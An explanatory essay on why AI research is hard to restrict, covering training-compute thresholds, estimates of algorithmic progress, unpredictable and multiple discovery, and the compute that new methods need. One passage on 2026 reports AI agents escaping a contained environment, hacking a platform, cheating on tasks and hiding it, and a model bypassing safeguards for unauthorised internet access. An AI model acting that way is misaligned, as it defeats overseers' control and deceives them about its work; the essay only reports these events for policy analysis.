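# Why AI Research Is Hard to Restrict: Unpredictable Discovery, Shared Benefits and Differing National Rules

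## What restricting AI research means and why it is proposed

Restrictions on AI research limit the search for new methods of building artificial intelligence. Rules on AI systems instead limit who may build or use a particular system. AI work has three stages. Research finds new methods, such as a new neural network design or a more efficient way to select training data. Development applies known methods to train a particular model. Deployment puts that model to use, either inside the company that made it or among the public.

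In practice the stages overlap, since researchers test many new methods by training models with them, often small ones. But a rule can restrict one stage without restricting another. In November 2026 Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, limited development by postponing the training of its next large model while its smaller-scale internal research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on the capabilities of future models. This promise restricts research but does not affect public release.

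A government can ban a line of research or control it, which means allowing the work to continue under monitoring. To do either, officials must act on at least one of six parts of the work. They can withhold funding or forbid others to provide it. They can license, register or question researchers. They can limit equipment, especially specialised chips in the case of AI. They can also require approval for experiments, forbid or delay publication, and block the export of chips, code or know-how.

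Proposals combine these in different ways. *Why a research ban?*, a web page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies mostly on restricting publication and on policing. It estimates, without evidence, that a law against publishing clever new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people, and it leaves the rest to police and intelligence agencies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, focuses more on people and equipment. Inspectors would track researchers and interview them regularly about their work, and export controls would keep chipmaking machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspection.

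### Compute and the training threshold

Most plans to restrain AI start with equipment because it is easier to find and count than ideas. Compute means the computing resources used for AI. A stock of chips is usually measured in operations per second, and a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips carry out. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the compute behind the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year.

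A training threshold is a legal limit on that total, above which the law forbids training or puts it under monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest general ability so far, may take 10,000 or even 100,000 of the processors known as GPUs, and a handful of factories make nearly all of the high-end ones. Running the finished model takes only a few GPUs. A government therefore has a far better chance of keeping a dangerous model out of circulation if it acts before training, because afterwards it would have to watch every small cluster able to run a copy.

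The trouble is that operations are only half of what determines ability. The other half is how well the developer uses them. Algorithmic progress means better methods that let a system reach the same ability with less compute, or more ability with the same compute. (Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms in the strict sense, but the effect on a threshold is the same.) Researchers express it through effective compute:

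effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

If a new method needs a quarter of the operations that the old one needed for the same result, the efficiency gain is 4, and a run of 10^24 operations with the new method is equivalent to a run of 4 × 10^24 with the old. A training threshold limits only the number of operations, while ability depends on that number multiplied by the efficiency gain.

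*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year through better hardware, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which the paper rounds down to a tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. A cap on the size of training runs removes the first two factors for anyone already at the cap but leaves the third, so a little under half of the yearly growth, measured in orders of magnitude, would continue.

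Barnett describes two ways this undermines the limit. Inside the monitored data centres, it eventually becomes possible to train a dangerous model below the threshold, so regulators have to lower it. Small, unmonitored clusters also gradually become sufficient to train such a model, which forces regulators to monitor smaller and smaller users. Once somebody can train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU, he thinks controlling AI through compute will probably no longer be possible. Carlsmith (2026) similarly points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that whatever compute escapes a restriction becomes more potent as methods improve. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the paper in a personal capacity, also thinks that restraining algorithms is significantly harder than restraining chips, because research is harder to monitor, verify or prevent.

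This is the main argument for restricting research. Barnett leaves the scope of such restrictions open but concludes that governments would probably need some to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

### How fast the required compute falls

Whether a threshold lasts for months or years depends on how fast the compute needed to reach a given ability falls, and nobody knows that rate well. Barnett cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. Much of that gap comes from researchers measuring different things.

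The low figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts text, and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of scale from the effect of better methods. They found that the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 8 months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or roughly 1.8 to 5 times a year. They looked only at pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this result with two similar rates from quite different data. The compute needed for image recognition halved every 9 months, and the price of running openly available models at a fixed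 score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.22 a year after an adjustment for cheaper hardware.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also led by Ho, measures ability with an index that combines many tests. This captures some of the gains from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason step by step. Its main estimate is a factor of 6 a year, with intervals that range from 2 to 50 depending on the family of models used.

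The high figure comes from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation whose researchers, including Barnett, also wrote the draft treaty. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) sorted models released from 2023 to 2025 by ability. At each level, he selected those that used less training compute than any predecessor and fitted a line to them. The slope gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year. An average using weights he chose himself was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

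Scher measures catch-up, meaning how soon others can match an ability with less compute once someone has reached it. This differs from how fast better methods advance the frontier, and it may be faster because followers already know the ability is possible. They can also train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its parent model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute.

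Scher's slopes vary widely, though, from about 2 times a year at one level of ability to about 30,000 times at another. A commenter under the post took this as a sign that the method is unreliable and blamed two models. When Scher removed them, the average fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median seems more robust. His overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200, so even he does not treat 60 as a best guess.

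*The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, finds error bars across the literature from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The rate is hard to measure because companies often do not disclose their training compute, tests soon become too easy to track progress, and some developers tune their models to the tests. The review estimates about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though its author says this guess might differ on another day.

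The effect on a threshold is easy to calculate. If the number of operations required falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / *r*^*t* after *t* years. The table starts from an ability that takes 10^25 operations and assumes that *r* stays constant.

| Yearly fall in compute | After one year | After two years | Time until 10^24 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
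| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 12 months |
| 60 times (Scher, weighted average) | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months |

After two years, the effects of the highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 400. At a threefold rate per year, a ban set at 10^24 still barely covers the ability in question. At a 60-fold rate, the compute needed for that ability has fallen below even 10^22, where the draft treaty would begin monitoring.

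The catch-up rate matters most to a regulator, because the worry is that a known ability will come to need little compute. But the historical rate may overstate how fast a threshold would erode. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, and a working cap would stop the supply of new ones, though the existing ones would remain. There is also evidence that some of the measured progress is a by-product of larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) compared older and newer methods at several scales and found that the advantage of the newer ones grew with scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Two such changes, the move to the transformer and a later rebalancing of model size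 against training data, accounted for 88% of the total gain they estimated. If they are right, holding compute constant would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

It is hard to know how much weight to put on this. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the headline result, at 10^23, is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The team also took its figure for better data from earlier literature instead of testing it. In its review, Epoch AI suspects that data accounts for much of the recent progress, partly because models kept improving over a year in which training compute hardly grew. I would read the evidence cautiously either way, but even a cap that slowed algorithmic progress to threefold a year would still need lowering within about two years.

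### Why the question became practical in 2026

In the summer of 2026 a swarm of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks without supervision, broke out of a contained environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview with Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), describes the agents as cheating on their assigned tasks and concealing it. In September OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The same month Anthropic's chief executive called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention could keep up. Within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google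 and xAI agreed with him. Much of the concern was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. A slowdown aimed at preventing this has to cover research as well as training.

Anthropic's delay followed on 30 November. It moved the start of pretraining from November to January, at least six weeks, and Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that he wanted legislation to go further than his company had, with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to build its successors and an exception for safety work. Rather than cap compute, he would have regulators block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety, though he proposed no values for those levels. Häggström (2026), in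 *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days nearly worthless because he thinks the danger calls for stopping altogether. Martin attributes the preference for pacing over pausing to a fatalistic belief in the industry that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. He also compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, since none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not take advantage.

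Turning these calls into a rule on research is difficult for three reasons. No one can specify a discovery in advance. Most AI methods have both useful and harmful applications. Countries also regulate research differently, so one may allow or even fund what another forbids.

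## Why a discovery cannot be identified and forbidden in advance

A law has to describe what it forbids so that researchers can tell whether they may run an experiment and a court can tell whether they broke the rule. This is routine for a known chemical or machine, but much harder for a discovery nobody has made, because a description precise enough to identify the discovery already contains much of it. For example, to forbid only the neural network design that later made large language models practical, a government in 2016 would have had to write down how the design works, and any competent engineer could have built it from the statute.

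Officials could instead ban findings by their effect, such as any method that halves the compute needed for a given ability, without knowing the method in advance. But researchers usually learn how large an effect is by running the experiment, so they will have made the discovery before anyone knows that the ban applies. Such a rule can stop people from publishing or using a finding, but not from making it.

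A government could instead forbid a direction of work, such as research on training efficiency. Most of the projects it stopped would have failed or produced something harmless. The ban could also miss the danger, because the harmful result may come from a field that nobody thought to include. In the 1960s, biologists studying how bacteria resist viruses found enzymes that cut DNA at specific sequences. Within about a decade, other biologists were using these enzymes to splice genes. A government that wanted to prevent genetic engineering in 1965 would have had to forbid research on bacterial defences, a field it had no reason to suspect.

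### Popper on predicting future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. Because the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, he concluded that we cannot predict the course of history either. His target was historicism, his name for the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, by naimisha_forest, quotes the argument from his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*.

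Only the second premise matters for research restrictions. Popper thought it convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He accepted that this was not a strict proof but said he had worked one out, which he published in *The Open Universe* in 1982. The proof concerns a predictor, human or machine, that tries to work out its own future results. Roughly, the predictor would have to do the work that leads to a result, and would then have the result rather than a prediction of it. Popper applied the same reasoning to whole societies of predictors, so a regulator cannot get around the problem by consulting every scientist in the country.

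Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people do not know yet, then nobody knows it yet, but this does not prove that any such knowledge exists. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know an answer they don't know. The objection seems logically right, but it is little help to a regulator. The article accepts that past discoveries often surprised everyone and that future ones probably will too, and surprises only have to be common, not logically inevitable, to cause trouble for a rule on research.

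People can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline, but not which research will lead to it. The same article mentions such foresight as a more practical objection, but doesn't pursue it. Some people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a set. A government that feared television in 1900 could have banned attempts to send moving pictures over a distance without knowing which work on light-sensitive materials or electron beams would make television possible.

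The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper distinguished conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place", from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, but Popper thought conditional predictions about it were still possible. For example, if researchers keep working on language models as they have, the compute needed for a given ability will probably keep falling, even though nobody can say in advance which methods will reduce it. A government can therefore have good reason to worry about a field without being able to identify which project in it is dangerous.

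### Collingridge's dilemma and the transformer

Even after a discovery, its effects can remain unclear for years. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called the resulting problem the dilemma of control. People cannot predict a technology's social effects early in its life, so "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time they can see the effects, the technology is often so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

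Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have anticipated the air pollution they would cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty of changing a technology to the people and institutions that adapt to it and acquire an interest in keeping it.

*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that this is not a true dilemma. One reason to doubt it is that knowledge grows and control weakens gradually, so there may be a period when people know enough to act and still can. With discoveries, though, late control is harder than Collingridge's example suggests, because a city can replace its cars over time, but nobody can make the world's engineers forget a published method.

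The transformer illustrates both kinds of ignorance. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time. The transformer compares all the words with one another at once, so specialised chips can do much of the computation in parallel. The paper mainly tested it on translation from English into German and French, with a smaller test on parsing English grammar. In 2018 OpenAI trained a transformer to predict the next word in a large collection of books, then adapted it to other language tasks. OpenAI later developed this model into the ones behind ChatGPT. *Why a research ban?* credits that single 2017 paper with starting the boom in large language models.

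A reviewer checking the project for dangers beforehand would have seen an attempt to improve machine translation. The researchers expected wider uses and wrote that they planned to try the design on images, audio and video, but that is far from forecasting general-purpose assistants that write software. A small trial would not have revealed how much the design mattered either, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that its advantage over the older network grew with the size of the training run. Small trials can also make an idea look more important than it is. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites industry reports that many ideas which do well in small experiments fail at larger scale. If inventors cannot tell which of their ideas will matter, a regulator working from their descriptions is unlikely to do better.

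In 2016, a ban on translation research would have blocked the project that produced the transformer, but other teams could have found the design while working on speech recognition or text summaries. A ban on new network designs for any kind of sequence would probably have prevented the transformer, but it would also have prevented work on predicting protein structures and detecting irregular heartbeats.

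### How often several people make the same discovery

Even if a government correctly guesses which group is about to make a dangerous finding and stops it, another group may make the same finding. Historians use the term "multiple discovery" for cases in which several people or groups make the same finding independently. The best-known early survey is a 1922 article by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists about 150 cases. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and four astronomers independently observed sunspots around 1611. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention combines elements that a culture already has, so once those elements are in place, somebody is likely to combine them. Merton (1963) noted that scientists, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out cases of multiple discovery.

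The sociologist Robert Merton made the boldest version of the claim in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), where he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought the discoveries that need a special explanation are those made only once, which he called singletons. Often the explanation is that everyone else stopped looking after the first publication.

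His example of Henry Cavendish is especially relevant to restriction. Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English chemist and physicist, left much of his work unpublished, and others later repeated it without knowing of his results. In the early 1770s he established how the force between electric charges weakens with distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current that Georg Ohm published in 1827. The delay before someone else published the same result ranged from little more than a decade to 46 years.

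Critics object that the multiples view explains too much. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) also reports complaints that some discoveries fit the pattern far better than others, that the theory does not account for singletons, and that it neglects the education, focus and passion of the people involved. The counts also depend on how loosely the compiler defines "the same discovery". If two inventors each build a telephone using different mechanisms, whether they have made one discovery or two is a matter of judgement. Multiples are easier for historians to find than uncontested discoveries because priority disputes leave plenty of records. Merton's explanation of singletons is plausible but makes his hypothesis hard to test, because a discovery made twice supports it and a discovery made once does not count against it.

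The historian of science Derek de Solla Price raised a statistical problem in 1963. Imagine 1,000 possible discoveries, each of which people make once on average, purely by chance. The share that exactly *k* people make is then

*P*(*k*) = *e*^−1 / *k*!

Price's model predicts that, of 1,000 possible discoveries, about 184 are made twice and 61 three times. This is close to the pattern in Merton's own collection of 264 multiples, which contained 179 pairs and 51 triples. But the model also implies that 368 of the 1,000 discoveries are never made during the period, so a long list of multiples can exist even when more than a third of possible discoveries are missed. The fit therefore shows that such lists cannot establish that discoveries are inevitable, though it does not prove the model right, since no one can count missed discoveries. The lists do support the weaker claim that stopping one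 discoverer is often not enough to prevent a discovery.

### The two discoveries of public-key cryptography

Public-key cryptography is the case that best fits a government's position, because an intelligence agency discovered it first and kept it secret. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, usually by courier. Armed forces needed enormous numbers of keys. In the 1960s James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, was looking for a way to avoid sharing secret keys in advance, although he assumed, like everyone else, that there wasn't one.

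Ellis changed his mind after reading an anonymous wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories about disguising speech on a phone line. The person receiving the call added noise to the line and subtracted it again at their own end. An eavesdropper heard only the noise, and the caller needed no secret. Ellis realised that the receiver could play an active part in encryption, and by 1970 he had written an internal paper showing that secure messages without a shared secret were possible in principle. To make this practical, he still needed a mathematical operation that anyone could perform but only the receiver could reverse.

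GCHQ's mathematicians looked for a method of public-key encryption without success until 1973, when Clifford Cocks, a recent recruit trained in number theory, heard about the problem. By his own account, he solved it in about half an hour. His method works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is extremely hard. A few months later, his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method, which lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. GCHQ did not use either method at the time, partly because they were impractical on the computers of the day, and it told nobody outside the intelligence community.

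Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, working in the United States, knew none of this when they published *New Directions in Cryptography* in 1976. It set out the general idea and a way to agree on keys that was essentially the same as Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found the RSA method, a close equivalent of Cocks's, and formally published it the following year. Ralph Merkle, then a student at Berkeley, had devised another way to agree on a key in 1974. *Restricting dangerous research* describes how the US National Security Agency resisted the new technology because it made it easier for anyone to keep secrets. Until then the government had held a near-monopoly on the best civilian cryptography. GCHQ did not reveal its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

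Public versions appeared about six years after Ellis's idea, four years after Cocks's method and two years after Williamson's. GCHQ knew exactly what the discovery was, which a regulator looking ahead would not, yet it could silence only its own staff. To forbid outside mathematicians from finding the same thing, it would have had to tell them what it was. A vaguer ban would have had to cover a large part of number theory, which few people then associated with any practical use.

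The GCHQ case is limited evidence that a secret discovery will be made again. We know about GCHQ's secret largely because other people repeated the discovery, which eventually left little reason to hide it. Secret findings that nobody has repeated would mostly still be secret, so the known cases make rediscovery look more certain than it is. The timing also made rediscovery more likely in this case. Banks and other companies had begun to need encryption, and computers were getting cheaper, so researchers on both sides of the Atlantic were facing the same problem with similar tools.

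### How much delay a restriction buys

A simple calculation shows why restriction tends to delay discoveries rather than prevent them. Suppose that *n* groups work independently and each has a probability *p* of making a certain finding in a given year. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 50 groups each have an independent 10% chance of making a discovery in a given year, the chance that at least one of them makes it is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If a restriction removes 45 of the groups, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The remaining groups can try again each year, so over several years the exponent becomes the number of groups multiplied by the number of years.

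| Groups still working | Chance within one year | Within five years | Within ten years | Time until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 7 weeks |
| 20 | 87.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4 months |
| 5 | 41.0% | 92.8% | 99.5% | 16 months |
| 1 | 10.0% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.6 years |

In this model, five groups are as likely to make the finding in ten years as fifty groups are in one. The wait is inversely proportional to the number of groups, so a ban that removes 90% of them makes it ten times as long. Each group removed adds more delay than the one before. Going from fifty groups to twenty adds only about ten weeks, while going from five to one adds more than five years.

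Scher informally estimates that making frontier research a crime would reduce the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. In the example, 10% corresponds to the five remaining groups. At 1%, the equivalent of one group working half-time, the chance of a discovery is about 5% a year, and the cumulative chance stays below 50% for 13 years. Supporters of a ban would consider that a success, because the proposals Scher builds on call for a halt until people can develop superintelligence safely, which requires a long delay but not a permanent one.

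These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that the groups are independent. Real research groups are not, because they read the same papers and often share the same mistaken beliefs. Suppose that all 50 groups rely on one assumption that has an even chance of being right. If it is right, each group has a 20% chance of success, and if it is wrong, nobody succeeds. Each group's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance that anyone makes the finding within a year drops from 99.5% to 50%. Removing 45 groups then lowers it only to 34%. When all the groups rely on the same assumption, most of them are redundant, so removing them reduces the chance of a discovery in the first year by less.

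Sharing also makes groups more productive, because they can build on each other's partial results. A ban that isolates the remaining groups would therefore reduce *p* as well as *n*. If five isolated groups have only a 3% chance each, the chance of a discovery within a year is 14% instead of 41%. This is a reason to expect that restricting communication as well as the work itself would lower the chance of a discovery further.

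Differences in skill can matter more than either. Suppose five of the 50 groups are excellent and each has a 50% chance of a discovery within a year, while the other 45 each have a chance of about 5.6%, so the average is still 10%. If a ban stops all but the five excellent groups, the chance that at least one makes a discovery within a year is still 97%. If five of the weaker groups remain instead, it is 25%. A ban that the leading companies obey but a few amateurs ignore would therefore delay a discovery much longer than we would expect from the number of groups left, while a ban that a well-funded government programme ignores would delay it much less.

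All these figures also hold each group's chance constant over time, but it may rise as computers improve and neighbouring fields advance, as it probably did for cryptography in the 1970s. AI systems that can do research would complicate the count further because they are very easy to copy. Copies of one model would tend to share the same blind spots, so a thousand of them could not be counted as a thousand independent groups.

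### Recognising a dangerous direction early

Some dangers can still be seen in advance. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split. He did not know which element would work, but he understood that the idea could lead to a bomb. In 1974, soon after the first gene-splicing experiments, biologists publicly called for a pause on some of them before any accident had happened. They could not have identified the danger while the field was still about bacteria and viruses, but they identified it while only a few laboratories had the technique. Collingridge's dilemma seems to rule out this intermediate period.

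Supporters of a ban on AI research can also argue from unpredictability, since they do not claim to know what the next discovery will be. *Why a research ban?* says that it might take one more breakthrough or five before AI systems can build better AI systems, and concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. It proposes forbidding the whole search for more powerful and efficient algorithms. If one accepts that approach, unpredictability does not refute the ban, but it does mean the ban must cover a great deal of harmless work to include the few dangerous results. How much harmless work depends on where the law draws the line, which Scher's paper on enforcement deliberately leaves open. *Restricting dangerous research* points out that nuclear secrets were easier to list, because a specific figure such as the critical mass of uranium-235 was an obvious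 thing to censor.

A government can also begin with a rough rule and revise it. Collingridge recommended something similar, that societies keep the ability to change course after a technology's effects appear rather than try to predict them better. For research, this could mean a technical body that can update a list of restricted topics, or a requirement that laboratories register certain experiments beforehand. It is easier for a reviewer to assess a particular experiment than for a legislator to imagine every future one.

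Legislatures are often slow to revise their rules. In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in animals at any dose, when scientists thought such substances were rare. Researchers later found that a large share of chemicals cause tumours in animals at very high doses. Congress did not relax the rule until 1996, and then only for pesticide residues. A technical body could move faster, but it would still be responding to findings already made. How much that matters depends on how long a finding takes to become dangerous. OpenAI's first language model based on the transformer came about a year after the translation paper, and two years after that, GPT-3 showed how far the approach could go. A regulator would have had time to act, but by 2020 the design was public and laboratories around the world were using it.

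## How much computing power and expertise a new AI method needs

Researchers need chips to test their ideas and the skill to come up with them, even when nobody can describe a discovery in advance. A government could limit either, but a limit works only if the research needs so many chips, or people with such rare skills, that officials can distinguish it from other work at universities and companies.

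Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how much compute it takes to develop new methods. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 from the US company Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This selection excluded widely cited ideas that never helped build a leading model.

For each innovation, he went back to the paper that introduced it and estimated two quantities. The first is the total number of operations used to train every model for the paper, including test versions with one part removed. The second is the hardware capacity, which is the number of operations per second that the researchers' chips could perform. A method can need few operations but a large hardware capacity. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, mostly because they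 rearrange a calculation without changing its result. Researchers can check such a method without training a whole model, but they may need hundreds of chips for a short time to see whether it is faster.

Barnett counts one H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, as about 10^15 operations per second. Real training runs achieve only part of that. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s, which fit in a single server, perform

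8 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.2 × 10^15 operations per second

The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, so this one server could repeat them in about three and a half hours. It could perform 10^21 operations in under four days. The table shows the same calculation for some of the other innovations.

| Innovation | Purpose | Total operations | Hardware used, in H100s | Time on eight H100s |
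|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Network design behind today's language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 0.08 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | Runs the transformer's word comparisons faster and with less memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.5 | 2.2 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Balance model size against training data | 1.05 × 10^23 | Not reported | About a year |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 | Not reported | 3.8 years |
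| ZeRO | Divides a model's memory among many chips | Negligible | 50 | Too few chips |
| PTD-P | Combines several ways of splitting one training run | Negligible | 480 | Too few chips |

Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations researchers could still have developed under a cap. A cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap on hardware at eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips probably won't slow it in rival countries.

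His data also show that the thresholds in the MIRI draft treaty would restrict little research by themselves. Two thirds of the innovations took less than 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring would begin, and none reached 10^24, the level at which the treaty would ban training. The treaty also applies its thresholds to each training run separately, whereas Barnett added up all the runs in a paper, so even more of the work would have gone unmonitored. This helps to explain why the treaty has separate rules on research.

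The hardware result is less certain than the operations result because only 23 of the 36 innovations have a hardware figure. Of those 23, 14 fit within eight H100s. Ten of the 13 without a figure took more than 10^22 operations, so the missing cases are mostly the larger computations. However, a cap on hardware doesn't stop anyone from running the same chips for longer.

### What the estimates leave out

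Barnett points out that his totals are incomplete. Papers rarely report failed experiments or early exploration, and he didn't count the earlier research each method built on or later studies that tested it at larger scale. His list also leaves out unpublished methods from closed laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which often work at the largest scales, and it excludes post-training.

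For a single idea, failures are probably the largest of these omissions. In *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*, Patel interviews two senior Google engineers, one of whom, Shazeer, helped invent the transformer. The interview includes a half-joking estimate that even a brilliant idea that seems certain to work has a 2% chance of working. Taken literally, that means an average of 50 attempts for each success. If every attempt used as much compute as the whole transformer paper, eight H100s could run all 50 in about a week. If each took 10^21 operations, the same server would need six months. Failures therefore add to the compute needed for even a small discovery, but a small group could still supply it. Researchers also usually abandon a bad idea long before they have used that much compute on it.

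Other considerations suggest that the totals are too high. The researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner, so they may have needed less compute than Barnett's figures, which are a minimum for what they used. He also thinks scarcity could push researchers towards methods that take little compute to develop and are most useful for small models. If so, a cap would encourage research that makes a training threshold obsolete.

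Among innovations that took a measurable number of operations, that number grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware capacity grew by a factor of about 2.1. Compute per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain just part of the increase. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. Barnett thinks caps at those levels may slow algorithmic progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what companies used to train frontier models in 2025.

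That projection is less reassuring for a regulator than it looks, because it extends a trend in how much computing power researchers used, which may be more than they needed. In Barnett's data, teams with more hardware also ran more operations, as one would expect if people use whatever hardware they have. A team limited to a tenth of the chips in 2028 might find the same method with smaller experiments, if those experiments reveal enough.

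### Finding an idea and proving it at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the best evidence that small experiments often reveal too little. Gundlach and his colleagues took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same score. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, including the move from the older LSTM network, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying their separate gains. Even with other studies' estimates for changes the team did not test, the total gain at small scale was less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

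Scale accounts for most of this gap, according to the study. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level it uses for 2023, it estimates that the move to an early form of the transformer contributed a factor of 352, the later rebalancing of model size and data 3.7, and all the smaller improvements together 2.6. These figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the team acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. If the pattern holds, a limit on compute makes important methods harder to discover as well as to use. Some methods might do worse than existing ones in small trials and better only at a scale the limit forbids.

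The rebalancing shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data, which favoured larger models. Later researchers traced the rule's error partly to the small models in the experiments. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022, finding that model size and data should grow together. The correction took about 10^23 operations, some 2,600 times as many as the transformer paper used. A group limited to a single server would have needed about a year to repeat it, and might well have kept following the wrong rule.

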